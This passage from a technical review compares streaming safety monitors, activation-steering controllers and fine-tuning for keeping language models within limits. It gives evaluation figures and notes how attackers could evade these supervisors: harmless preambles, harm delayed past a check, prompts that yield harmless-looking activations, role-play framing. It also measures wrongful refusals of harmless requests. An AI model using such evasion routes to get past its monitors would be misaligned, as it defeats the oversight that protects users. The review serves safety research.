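
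Mishra and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request for ways into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One model declines, and the other opens with "Sure!" and starts listing steps. The first few words show whether the model is complying, which is what the labels measure. Much of the early detection in this study, and probably in *PGuard*'s, may therefore come from recognising compliance. This is useful for ordinary harmful requests, but it gives little reason to expect good results on a response that opens harmlessly and breaks a rule 400 tokens later.

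In the same data, a supervisor that became suspicious at a malicious prompt and never revised that suspicion would usually be wrong about the response, because at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model, but only 18 drew one from all seven.

The labels are also somewhat noisy. Two people checked 1,050 of the responses, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. Even a perfect supervisor would therefore appear to make mistakes when judged by one person's labels or the other's.

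### Waiting for several flagged tokens

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor called the Streaming Content Monitor, which can stop a response early. It is a separate transformer of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that reads the prompt and the response so far and scores each new token. The network has no recurrent state, but the stopping rule adds a very small one, a running count of the tokens that score above a threshold. The software ends the response when the count reaches $k$.

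To train the monitor, the researchers built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a label for every token. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, a program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the function words, such as prepositions, as harmless. These labels are easy to produce but crude. In a sentence from a hacking guide that tells the reader to find the victim's email address, the program marks "email" as harmful, so the monitor has to learn from context when such a word indicates harm.

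The researchers also wanted the token scores to agree with a verdict on the whole response, which the network makes at the last token during training. They added a penalty based on the rule that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token:

$$\text{penalty} = -\log(1 - c_{\text{whole}} + c_{\text{whole}}\, c_{\text{max}})$$

Here $c_{\text{whole}}$ is the probability that the whole response is harmful and $c_{\text{max}}$ is the highest score of any token. If the network scores the whole response 0.9 but no token above 0.2, the penalty is about 1.27, and it drops to about 0.05 if one token scores 0.95. For the largest monitor, training without the penalty lowered the detection rate from 97.2% to 92.4% and the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 0.7%, so the penalty mainly makes the monitor flag more often.

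The table compares the monitor with ordinary classifiers of the same size trained only on complete responses. The scores are macro F1 percentages, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses.

| Model size | Ordinary classifier, finished text | Ordinary classifier, text in progress | Streaming Content Monitor, text in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
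| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The ordinary classifiers did much worse on unfinished text, mainly because they raised too many false alarms. The largest one stopped 37% of harmless responses. Both kinds of model can attend to the entire prefix, so the monitor's advantage comes from its training, not from better memory. At 7 billion parameters, the monitor also appeared to beat the ordinary classifier reading finished text. That result deserves less weight, because the ordinary classifier of that size did worse than the one with 1.5 billion parameters and was probably poorly trained.

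The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of the tokens on average. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of flags that were correct from about 84% to 98% and lowered the detection rate from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues used $k = 4$ in the main comparison, so three words that the monitor labels harmful can appear before it stops the response.

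These scores come from a test set drawn from the same collection as the training data, and the monitor scores much lower on other data. In the *PGuard* team's tests, the 7-billion-parameter monitor scored an F1 of 0.973 on FineHarm but averaged only about 0.75 on the other seven benchmarks. Li and colleagues warn that the monitor may miss types of harm that its training data don't cover.

Counting flagged tokens works best when the supervisor's scores are steady, and memory seems to help with this. On S-Eval, the scores of *PGuard*'s moving-average variants stayed above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row in about 93% of the texts they flagged, compared with 60% to 69% for the stateless variants. Some of this difference is automatic, because averages change slowly, and a steady score can still be wrong. But software that waits for several flags would lose fewer detections with the steadier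 supervisor.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors that arise when a supervisor reacts to isolated words. A harmless conversation between biologists may contain the same technical terms as a request for help with a weapon. The paper's supervisor is a linear probe that averages its scores over 16 tokens, like the one Cunningham and colleagues built. The main change is in training, which compares the label with the average score of the eight highest-scoring windows in a conversation. The supervisor therefore needs eight high-scoring windows to classify a conversation as harmful, but neighbouring windows overlap, so one extreme token can raise all eight.

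They also penalised uneven scores in harmless conversations. Applying the same penalty to harmful conversations made detection worse, apparently because the evidence of harm can be in several separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration. This is a reason to give the supervisor some kind of memory.

With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, the new method raised the detection rate by about 36% relative to strong streaming baselines. When running, it smooths its scores with a moving average, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe does, so the improvement again comes from better training with the same small memory. The improvement was larger in conversations about chemical weapons than in more general tests of high-stakes conversations. The weapons conversations were about ten times as long, at roughly 3,000 tokens, which fits the idea that combining evidence matters more in long texts.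 But the general tests also defined harm more vaguely, and the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

### Judging a text that isn't finished

Some errors occur because the supervisor can't yet see the rest of the response. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that contains the words "how to overdose". A streaming supervisor may stop it at "overdose", even if the sentence would have gone on to explain prevention. A supervisor can also miss harmful text when a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) hides the harmful intent among innocent-looking tokens. Better memory would not prevent the first error, because the model has not yet written the words that show the sentence is about prevention.

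Their remedy is to forecast the rest of the text in words. A small streaming guard with 0.6 billion parameters scores each token. When it flags one, a second copy of the guard, with a trained adapter, writes a summary of how the response will probably continue, reasons about the whole response and classifies it. The software stops the response only if both copies classify it as unsafe. To train the adapter, the researchers cut responses off at random points and had GPT-4o write the forecasts and the reasoning. Another model then removed forecasts that did not match the real continuation.

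The experiments tested the system on responses from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 judged the outcomes. The table gives averages for GPT-4o over four kinds of jailbreak and four sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Supervisor | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original streaming guard | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| With extra safety training only | 12.0% | 28.7% |
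| With forecasting only | 17.1% | 7.1% |
| With both | 12.5% | 7.2% |

Forecasting removed about three quarters of the wrongful refusals. It did not reduce the number of missed jailbreaks, because the second copy starts work only after a flag and can only cancel it. The pattern was the same with DeepSeek-R1, where adding forecasting to the extra training cut refusals from 20.9% to 9.4%.

The reduction in successful jailbreaks came from the extra safety training, and the explanation for it is less convincing. Wang and colleagues compute one training gradient from the forecasting examples and another from token-level safety labels. They keep only the part of the forecasting gradient that lies along the safety gradient:

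$$g_{\text{update}} = g_{\text{safety}} + c\, g_{\text{safety}} = (1 + c)\, g_{\text{safety}}$$

The number $c$ measures how closely the two gradients agree. The update is a multiple of the ordinary safety gradient, so the forecasting examples can change the size of each step but normally not its direction. The version without this method performed almost exactly like the original guard, which suggests that the comparison removed all the additional safety training. The guard may have improved simply because it was trained on more jailbroken responses, labeled by a larger guard in the same family.

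A written forecast also takes time. The generator keeps writing while the second copy reasons, so in a live stream the user could read more of a harmful passage before the software stops it. *AERIC* (2026) describes a way to anticipate harm that takes less computation. A small classifier computes a score for future hazard directly from the generator's activations, and a moving average smooths the score.

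### Replayed texts and live responses

In most of these tests, the researchers ran the supervisor over finished text and recorded where it would have raised a flag. This measures detection, but it doesn't show what a user would have received or whether the supervisor would have enforced anything. Mishra and colleagues say they did not run their stop-or-continue monitor from end to end, so their results don't show how often it would cut off a safe answer or miss a harmful one, or how much a user would already have read by the time it stopped the text.

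Replaying texts can give nearly accurate results for a supervisor that only stops text, provided that the generator under supervision wrote them. *PGuard*'s main benchmarks are fixed collections, so the supervisor read the activations of a Qwen model as it processed responses that it had not necessarily written. In one smaller test on jailbreak prompts, Qwen3.5-Flash wrote the responses itself, and the supervisor detected 86.4% of the unsafe ones, with 95% of its flags correct. Those percentages match 19 detections out of 22 unsafe responses and one false alarm, which is too small a sample for firm conclusions. *FreoStream* used more suitable texts, newly generated by the models it was meant to protect.

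The researchers would also have to record what the user had already seen when the text stopped. Suppose a 1,000-token response contains a dangerous instruction between tokens 60 and 100. A flag at token 90 would count as early, in the first tenth of the text, but three quarters of the instruction would already be on the screen. If the instruction instead began at token 500, a flag at token 400 would count as late, even though it would stop the text before any of the instruction appeared. A better measure would be the share of harmful words released before the stop. FineHarm's labels would allow a rough version of this measure, but Li and colleagues report the position of the stop as a share of the response.

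Even a careful replay ends when the supervisor flags the text, but a real user can rephrase the question and try again. Mishra and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about the monitor could open with a harmless preamble or delay the harmful part until after a check. That would remove the early signs of compliance that much of the measured detection seems to depend on. *PGuard* likewise acknowledges that its fixed jailbreak benchmarks don't show whether the supervisor can withstand attackers who adapt over several turns, and it names role-play and fictional framing as possible ways around the supervisor.

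## Experiments in which a controller alters the generator's activations

A supervisor that stops the text can only cut a bad response short, while one that alters activations could in principle turn it into a good one. Ordinary steering adds a ready-made direction $d$, such as one associated with refusing, to the activations $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The strength $\alpha$ is the same for every prompt and every token. A strength high enough to make the generator refuse a dangerous request may also make it refuse a harmless one. A controller, here a supervisor that alters activations, determines when to steer and how strongly.

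*Towards Neural Programming Interfaces* (Brown, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to train a second network to alter a generator's activations. The network reads hidden activations from GPT-2 and writes altered ones back, while GPT-2's weights stay fixed. Its training borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to fool another. The researchers used it to control GPT-2's choice of nouns, steer it away from particular topics and filter offensive language. They reported that the text stayed mostly fluent when GPT-2 generated without random sampling. This showed that a network can learn to make such changes, although GPT-2 is far weaker than the generators in later experiments.

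### Setting the strength from the prompt

In *Guiding Giants*, Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025) built a controller that sets the steering strength for each prompt. The steering direction is fixed. To compute it, they averaged the generator's output vectors for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", subtracted the average for phrases such as "Sure" and "Here is", and scaled the result to length 1.

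The controller is a small feedforward network. It reads the activations of the last third of the generator's layers at the final token of the prompt, and outputs an overall strength $s$ and a weight $w_l$ between 0 and 1 for each layer $l$. The software then adds

$$\Delta h_l = 2\, s\, w_l\, d$$

at every layer while the generator writes. The factor of 2 is a setting that the researchers chose by validation. If $w_l$ is 0.5, a prompt with $s = 0.95$ gets 0.95 of the refusal direction at that layer, and a prompt with $s = 0.05$ gets almost none.

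Training pushes $s$ towards 1 for harmful prompts and towards 0 for harmless ones:

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\,(s - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\; s^2$$

The generator's response doesn't appear in this loss. The controller learns to classify prompts, and the refusal direction does the rest.

The layer weights don't appear in the loss either. Hegazy and colleagues argue that the weights are trained indirectly, because they share a hidden layer with $s$. But training can change that shared layer without changing the connections that turn its output into layer weights, so nothing in training favours values that make refusal more likely. The weights averaged 0.509, close to the 0.5 that an untrained output of this kind would give. Replacing them all with 0.5 lowered refusals on one benchmark from 93.0% to 71.8%, so the particular values mattered,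 but it is doubtful that the controller learned them.

The table gives refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B. ToxicChat contains real users' prompts to a chatbot. The jailbreak prompts come from a collection of prompts that people shared online, and AdvBench is a list of openly harmful requests. CAST, ACT and ITI are other steering methods.

| Method | ToxicChat | Jailbreak prompts | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
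| Generator alone | 32.0% | 12.2% | 91.5% |
| CAST | 46.0% | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| ACT | 30.0% | 66.0% | 83.9% |
| ITI | 49.6% | 68.9% | 89.1% |
| Controller | 93.0% | 78.9% | 98.8% |

These gains are large, and Mistral-7B's were similar or larger. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the controller's lead over ITI nearly disappeared on ToxicChat prompts, of which the controller refused 91.0% and ITI 89.4%. ITI did better on jailbreak prompts (87.2% to 78.0%).

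The ToxicChat figure is hard to interpret. The paper calls the test prompts toxic but doesn't say how many it used or how it selected them, and ToxicChat also contains many harmless prompts, for which a high refusal rate would be a fault. The scoring is also partly circular, because it first checks for refusal phrases from the same list that defined the steering direction, with GPT-4o as a second judge. A response could therefore count as a refusal because steering had inserted an apology, whatever came after it. The study also can't show whether the controller beats ordinary safety training, because none of the baselines was a fine-tuned model.

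The controller reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the controlled Llama-3.1-8B won 49.8% of comparisons with the original, where 50% would mean no difference. Its score fell from 77.6% to 77.1% on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and from 63.0% to 60.8% on MMLU, a broad exam. Mistral-7B had a larger drop, from 69.8% to 65.4% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. However, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of plain instructions, and the harmful ones came from a different dataset of conversations, so the controller may have learned to tell them apart partly by style. A better test would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, but the paper reports no results for such questions.

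Unlike a recurrent supervisor, this controller reads only the last token of the prompt and has no memory during generation. Through attention, that token's activations can summarise the whole prompt, but $s$ and $w_l$ stay the same throughout the response. The controller therefore does nothing when a harmless-looking prompt leads to a response that becomes dangerous after 300 tokens, and if it misclassifies a harmless prompt as harmful, it steers the entire response towards refusal. Hegazy and colleagues warn that an attacker could write a harmful prompt that produces harmless-looking activations, which would in effect turn the controller off.

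### Feedback across layers and over time

A more responsive controller would measure the effect of its changes and keep correcting them. Engineers often do this with PID control, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. All three depend on the error, the gap between the target and the current measurement.

Suppose a room loses 2 kilowatts of heat, and a heater supplies 1 kilowatt for each degree the room is below its target. Under this proportional control, the room settles two degrees too cold, because a smaller gap, or error, would produce too little heat. The integral term adds up past errors, so the heating keeps increasing until the gap closes. By then the sum may be so large that the room overshoots. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces the heating as the room nears its target.

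*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* applies this recipe to a language model, but with layers in place of time. The error $r(k)$ at layer $k$ is the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts, such as non-toxic and toxic ones. The steering vector for that layer is

$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i \sum_{j<k} r(j) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big)$$

where the three $K$ values are fixed settings. Suppose the errors along one direction are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 at three successive layers, and the settings are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. Proportional control would add 0.5 at the third layer. The integral term contributes another 0.16 and the derivative term subtracts 0.005, for a total of 0.655.

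The integral term therefore accumulates across layers, not tokens. Developers compute all the vectors beforehand from averages over many texts. In the main version, they apply each layer's vector before measuring the error at the next layer, so later vectors correct what earlier ones missed. This feedback happens only during calibration. Once the generator is running, it gets the same vectors at every token, whatever it is writing. The finished system is fixed steering with better-chosen vectors, and it has no memory of the response.

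In a test on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, the method reduced the share of outputs that a classifier rated toxic from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama3-8B and from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma2-2B. Most of the reduction came from steering in general, since the same method without the integral and derivative terms reached 1.21% and 0.68%. The extra terms probably help only a little, and the Llama results varied by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points between runs.

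Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, built a controller that does accumulate error over time. The generator in this case controls a robot arm. It is OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements as tokens. The researchers picked ten neurons associated with words such as "up" and "forward". (A neuron here is a unit inside an MLP that adds its own fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by a number that depends on the input.) At each time step $t$, the controller replaces that number with

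$$\alpha_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I\, S_t + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1}), \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the gap between the desired height or speed of the arm and the measured one, and $S_t$ is the running sum of the gaps so far. With the paper's settings of 4, 0.5 and 1, a constant gap of 0.2 metres gives a signal of 1.1 at the third step and 2.8 at the twentieth. The running sum is a small recurrent state, since the controller updates it at every step and it never grows in size. Of the controllers described in this section, this one comes closest to a recurrent supervisor, although its memory follows a fixed formula.

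A second version used a network trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for both steering and finishing the task. It started from the PID controller's behaviour, and each task needed its own network. The table averages the results over four groups of simulated tasks. The last column shows the largest amount by which the arm's speed exceeded 20 cm/s, which is the researchers' preferred measure of speed steering.

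| Controller | Task success, height steering | Task success, speed steering | Speed above 20 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4% | 71.4% | 3.01 |
| Fixed strength of 5 | 70.8% | 71.6% | 3.03 |
| Fixed strength of 20 | 27.4% | 1.9% | 4.19 |
| PID | 71.0% | 72.5% | 3.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.9% | 76.1% | 2.95 |

Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback keeps the robot working where strong fixed steering ruins its performance. Their figures support that, but the controllers hardly steered the arm, which moved no faster than without steering and at nearly the same average height. A weak fixed setting preserved success about as well. The controllers had more effect on a second set of tasks, BridgeData V2, where the reinforcement-trained version raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and task success from 40% to 48.9%. Fixed steering reached 25.2 cm/s there, but success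 fell to 14.9%.

Applying the method to text would require a measurement to replace height. The simulator reports a robot's exact height at each step. To enforce a limit on what a model says, a classifier would have to estimate at each token how far the response was from breaking the rule. The integral term would then add up the classifier's mistakes along with the real errors.

### Following a learned forecast

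*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RE-Control, which recomputes its change to the generator's activations at every token. Its controller is a value function, a feedforward network of two or three layers that takes the generator's last-layer activations as input and predicts the reward the finished response will receive. This prediction plays the same role as $V$ in the theory section, but it is an expected reward rather than a probability. The reward comes from a separate model trained on human preferences.

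To train the value function, the researchers let the unmodified generator answer prompts and scored the answers. The value function is trained to predict the score at the last token and, at every earlier token, to match its own prediction one token later. During generation, the software computes which small change to the current activations would raise the prediction most and makes that change. It may repeat this step several times before the generator picks a token. The value function has no memory, and the software computes the change afresh for each token.

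In the experiments, the software altered only the last layer, so the method is closer to re-weighting than its name suggests. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) writes the step as

$$y_t \sim \text{softmax}\big(W(z_t + u_t) + b\big)$$

where $z_t$ is the last-layer activation, $u_t$ is the change, and $W$ and $b$ convert activations into logits. Multiplying out the bracket shows that the change simply adds $W u_t$ to the logits. No later layer processes the altered activation, and the vectors the generator stores for this position stay as they were. The change can therefore affect the rest of the response only through the token chosen now. A change at a middle layer would also alter what later tokens read through attention. Kong and colleagues left changes to those stored vectors for future work.

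They tested Vicuna-7B on prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each of 300 prompts, GPT-4 compared the model's response with the one humans preferred in the dataset. The strongest competing method was controlled decoding, which re-weights candidate tokens by a learned score.

| Method | Win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 57.6% | 5.89 |
| Fixed steering vector | 64.3% | 5.91 |
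| Instructions in the prompt | 66.0% | 5.91 |
| Controlled decoding | 74.6% | 6.11 |
| RE-Control | 75.6% | 6.21 |
| RE-Control with instructions | 80.3% | 6.27 |

RE-Control's substantial lead over a fixed vector is good evidence for adjusting the change at each token. Its lead over controlled decoding is one percentage point, well within chance for 300 prompts. With Falcon-7B, RE-Control had a higher win rate than controlled decoding (58.0% to 49.6%) but a much lower average reward (3.51 to 4.40). Kong and colleagues suspect that controlled decoding was exploiting flaws in the reward model.

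They also report that RE-Control beat two forms of fine-tuning on Vicuna, with an average reward of 6.21 against 6.09 for PPO and 6.05 for DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The reward comparison somewhat favours RE-Control, because its value function had learned to predict the same reward model's scores. RE-Control also had a higher GPT-4 win rate, which doesn't have this problem.

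RE-Control steers the text towards a higher expected reward, but it doesn't enforce a limit, because it can output a token without the expected reward reaching any minimum. In one example, Vicuna answered a question about lying one's way to the top of an organisation with a list of tactics, while the controlled version recommended honesty. A limit would require that result every time. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), a successor, uses the same kind of value network and adds training terms based on preferred and rejected responses. This may improve the network's reward predictions, but it doesn't add a hard limit.

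### A guarantee for the activations

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, distinguish steering, which pushes activations in a helpful direction, from control, which keeps them in a specified region. LiSeCo does the second. It starts with a linear probe at each layer, trained to predict a score such as the probability that the text is toxic, $\sigma(W^\top x)$, from the activation $x$. If the score exceeds a chosen limit $p$, the software adds the smallest change that brings it back to the limit:

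$$\theta = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - W^\top x}{\lVert W \rVert^2}\, W$$

If the score is within the limit, the software changes nothing.

Suppose $W = (3, 4)$, an activation has $W^\top x = 2$, and the limit is 10%. The probe's toxicity score is 88%. The logarithm is $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.197$ and $\lVert W \rVert^2$ is 25, so the change is $-0.168\,W$, or about $(-0.50, -0.67)$. This brings $W^\top x$ to −2.197, which gives a score of exactly 10%. The change comes from a single formula, so the guarantee holds by construction. When Cheng and Amo Alonso checked three generators, the altered activations fell within the required range. LiSeCo has no recurrent state and treats each token and each layer separately.

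The guarantee about the probe's score does not extend to the generated text. The researchers had the generators continue short text openings and scored the results for toxicity, negative sentiment or language. Lowering the limit consistently reduced the number of toxic or negative continuations, but some remained even when the software held the probe's score near 1%. The guarantee would extend to the text only if the probe were right about every activation the generator could produce, and in the middle layers the probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity and just over 80% for sentiment.

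The formula suggests a further reason. Every change is a multiple of $W$, so it moves the activation only along the direction that the probe reads. If the generator also represents toxicity in another direction, the change does not affect that part. A low score may then mean that the probe no longer detects the toxicity, even though it remains in the text.

Making English text continue in Spanish worked much better. On text like the training data, a language classifier gave the continuations an average probability of being Spanish of 0.987 for Llama-3-8B, 0.988 for Mistral-7B and 0.913 for Gemma-2-2B. With the same probes on unfamiliar text, the averages fell to 0.889, 0.931 and 0.287 for computer code, and Gemma's fell to 0.607 for speeches from the European Parliament, often because it wrote French or Portuguese. The calculation still brought every probe score within its limit in these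 tests, so a score can meet the limit even when much of the output isn't Spanish.

LiSeCo also worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted quality. Gemma, for example, needed several tokens to switch languages. Cheng and Amo Alonso recommend using LiSeCo to prevent the unwanted quality rather than to correct it. This is a serious weakness for a safety limit because an attacker can often put harmful text in the prompt.

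### How strong steering damages the text

If a controller steers too weakly, the unwanted behaviour survives. The obvious remedy is to steer harder, but this eventually ruins the text. Hegazy and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying the multiplier that they had set to 2:

| Multiplier | ToxicChat prompts refused | Jailbreak prompts refused | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.2% | 28.4% | 49.9% |
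| 1 | 68.7% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 94.8% | 81.0% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 42.1% |

Raising the strength multiplier to 2 produced many more refusals with almost no drop in the win rate on ordinary prompts. Raising it from 2 to 4 increased refusals by only about two percentage points and lowered the win rate by nearly eight. A perfect controller would give ordinary prompts a strength of zero, so the multiplier would not affect them. The falling win rate therefore suggests that the controller gives some harmless prompts a small strength, which a large multiplier makes noticeable.

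Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, explains why text collapses under strong steering. He added increasing multiples of a single neuron's vector to the activations. Before each later step, the generator rescales the activation to a standard length, which discards its size and keeps only its direction. What matters is therefore $g$, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the original activation. The two are usually almost at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between the result and the added vector is

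$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1 + g^2}}$$

At $g = 0.3$ the cosine is about 0.29, and the activation still points mostly in the direction set by the text. At $g = 1.5$ it is 0.83, and the added vector dominates. When $g$ is large enough, the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the text contains, and the output turns into repetition or scrambled words.

In Qwen and Llama models, the output collapsed when the added vector was 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the activation. In Gemma models, it collapsed at a ratio of only 0.31. Simple switches, such as making the generator reply in Chinese, need a cosine of about 0.3, which corresponds to nearly the same ratio as Gemma's limit. There is therefore a wide range of strengths at which steering works and the text stays coherent in Qwen and Llama, but almost no such range in Gemma. A strength that suits one generator can destroy the output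 of another, so developers have to set it relative to the length of the activations. These thresholds come from single neurons, and a vector added at every layer may cause damage at different ratios.

A controller that follows a learned forecast can also change the activations too much. When Kong and colleagues made RE-Control's steps larger, the reward rose and then fell. With too many steps per token, diversity and coherence dropped nearly to zero, which they attribute to the controller exploiting errors in the forecast. Small steps and a limit on their number kept the text readable. LiSeCo avoids much of the problem by making the smallest change that satisfies the probe, and its continuations were about as predictable to another language model as unsteered text.

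Refusal rates can't reveal this kind of damage. Hegazy and colleagues identified refusals by keyword, so a response that repeated "I cannot" until it reached the length limit would count as one. They tested ordinary ability on prompts where the controller should have been nearly inactive. To find out whether strong steering produces usable refusals, researchers would have to score the quality of the steered responses.

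## Comparisons with fine-tuning

A developer who wants a generator to respect a limit can fine-tune it instead of adding a supervisor. Safety fine-tuning usually trains the generator on harmful requests paired with acceptable answers, or rewards it for responses that people prefer, until its own weights make the unwanted text unlikely. No published study appears to compare a recurrent supervisor with safety fine-tuning on a current chat model. The closest evidence comes from studies of supervisors with little or no memory, and much of it concerns small generators or goals other than safety.

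### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between a supervisor network and fine-tuning uses the same generator and the same training examples for both. Even then, the examples can suit one method better, as they probably did when FUDGE beat fine-tuning on couplets (0.44 to 0.21).

Researchers should also compare the two systems at the same false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests a system refuses. Suppose a fine-tuned generator refuses 2% of harmless requests and answers 10% of attacks, while a supervised one refuses 4% and answers 5%. The supervised generator may answer fewer attacks only because its supervisor is stricter. A fine-tuned generator has no threshold to adjust, but researchers could raise the supervisor's threshold until the supervised generator also refuses 2% of harmless requests. If it then answers 12% of attacks, fine-tuning was the better method.

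The tests need prompts unlike those used in training, because either method can learn the style of its training prompts instead of the rule. The choice of attacks can also bias the comparison. Fine-tuning will look weak on prompts that were collected because they had beaten safety-trained models, and a classifier will look weak on attacks designed to get past it.

Few studies come close to this standard. Hegazy and colleagues, for example, tested their steering controller without any fine-tuned baseline.

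### Freezing the generator or training it too

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *Director*, ran one of the more even tests. They gave a generator a second output, called a classifier head, which reads the final activations at each position. For every token in the vocabulary, it estimates the probability that the text will be acceptable if that token comes next. The software combines this with the generator's own probability:

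$$P(x) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x)\, P_{\text{class}}(x)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the same re-weighting as in FUDGE, except that the head scores the whole vocabulary at once. A larger $\gamma$ gives the head more influence. If the generator gives two candidates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the head scores them 0.2 and 0.8, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 changes the combined probabilities from 27% and 73% to 9% and 91%.

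In the main version, the researchers trained the head and the generator together, alternating between ordinary and labeled text. In another version, they froze the generator and trained only the head. Both versions have a supervisor with no recurrent state, so comparing them shows how much a supervisor gains when the generator's weights can adapt to it.

For the safety test, a dialogue model with 400 million parameters replied to toxic comments from Wikipedia. Without a supervisor, it tended to give toxic replies. A second test measured how often a dialogue model contradicted itself. Separately trained classifiers judged the replies.

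| System | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 60.7% | 77.0% |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 88.0% |
| Head on a frozen generator | 77.5% | 91.4% |
| Head and generator trained together | 90.3% | 92.1% |

The frozen version achieved just over half of joint training's improvement on safety and nearly all of it on contradictions. Freezing was therefore a serious handicap on safety, the task closest to this report's question, but not on contradictions. The quality of ordinary conversation, measured by overlap with human replies, barely changed in either version.

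A third task, avoiding repetition, included a true fine-tuning baseline. Unlikelihood training changes the generator's weights so that it gives repeated tokens a lower probability. GPT-2 Medium scored 74.8 by itself and 34.3 with the head added and its own weights frozen, where lower scores are better. Unlikelihood training scored 32.1 when applied to individual tokens and 16.3 when applied to sequences the model had generated. Part of that last improvement came from shorter outputs, which have fewer chances to repeat anything. A program can check for repetition, and a simple rule that blocked repeated three-token sequences scored 21.0, which was also better than the head on a frozen generator.

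The frozen version might have done better with a larger supervisor. Its head was a single linear layer, and Arora and colleagues report that extra layers improved its accuracy in preliminary tests. The classifier's safety scores were also higher than human ratings. The classifier rated 90% of the jointly trained model's replies safe and 61% of the original model's, while people who judged 150 replies from each system rated 71% and 36% safe. The gap between the systems remained large, but the original model had no safety training, and a modern chat model would leave less room for improvement.

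### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on larger generators, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make the generator bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. The comparison covered 500 concepts. For each concept, all the trained methods had the same pool of 144 training examples, but the fine-tuning methods used only the half that contained the concept.

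A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept in broken sentences. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the test instructions and measured the score on the other half.

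The table shows results at layer 20 of each generator and the average over all four combinations of generator and layer. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for the generator to include the concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning by training small matrices and adding them to the original weights.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
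|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.714 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Small additions to the weights | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

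Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting works best, followed by fine-tuning, and that most steering methods do much worse. Their results clearly support this for ordinary steering vectors. But their ranking counts LoReFT, the best method after prompting, as fine-tuning, even though it learns changes to the activations and leaves the original weights unchanged. The results therefore don't show that changing weights works better than changing activations. The score for full fine-tuning is also less certain than the others, because it covers only 20 concepts on the smaller generator.

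Later work has changed the order. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, observed that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering treats every token alike. Their method, A-PSR, adds a learned vector $z$ at every layer and lets the activation $h_i$ set the strength:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\, \text{ReLU}(w \cdot h_i + b)\, z$$

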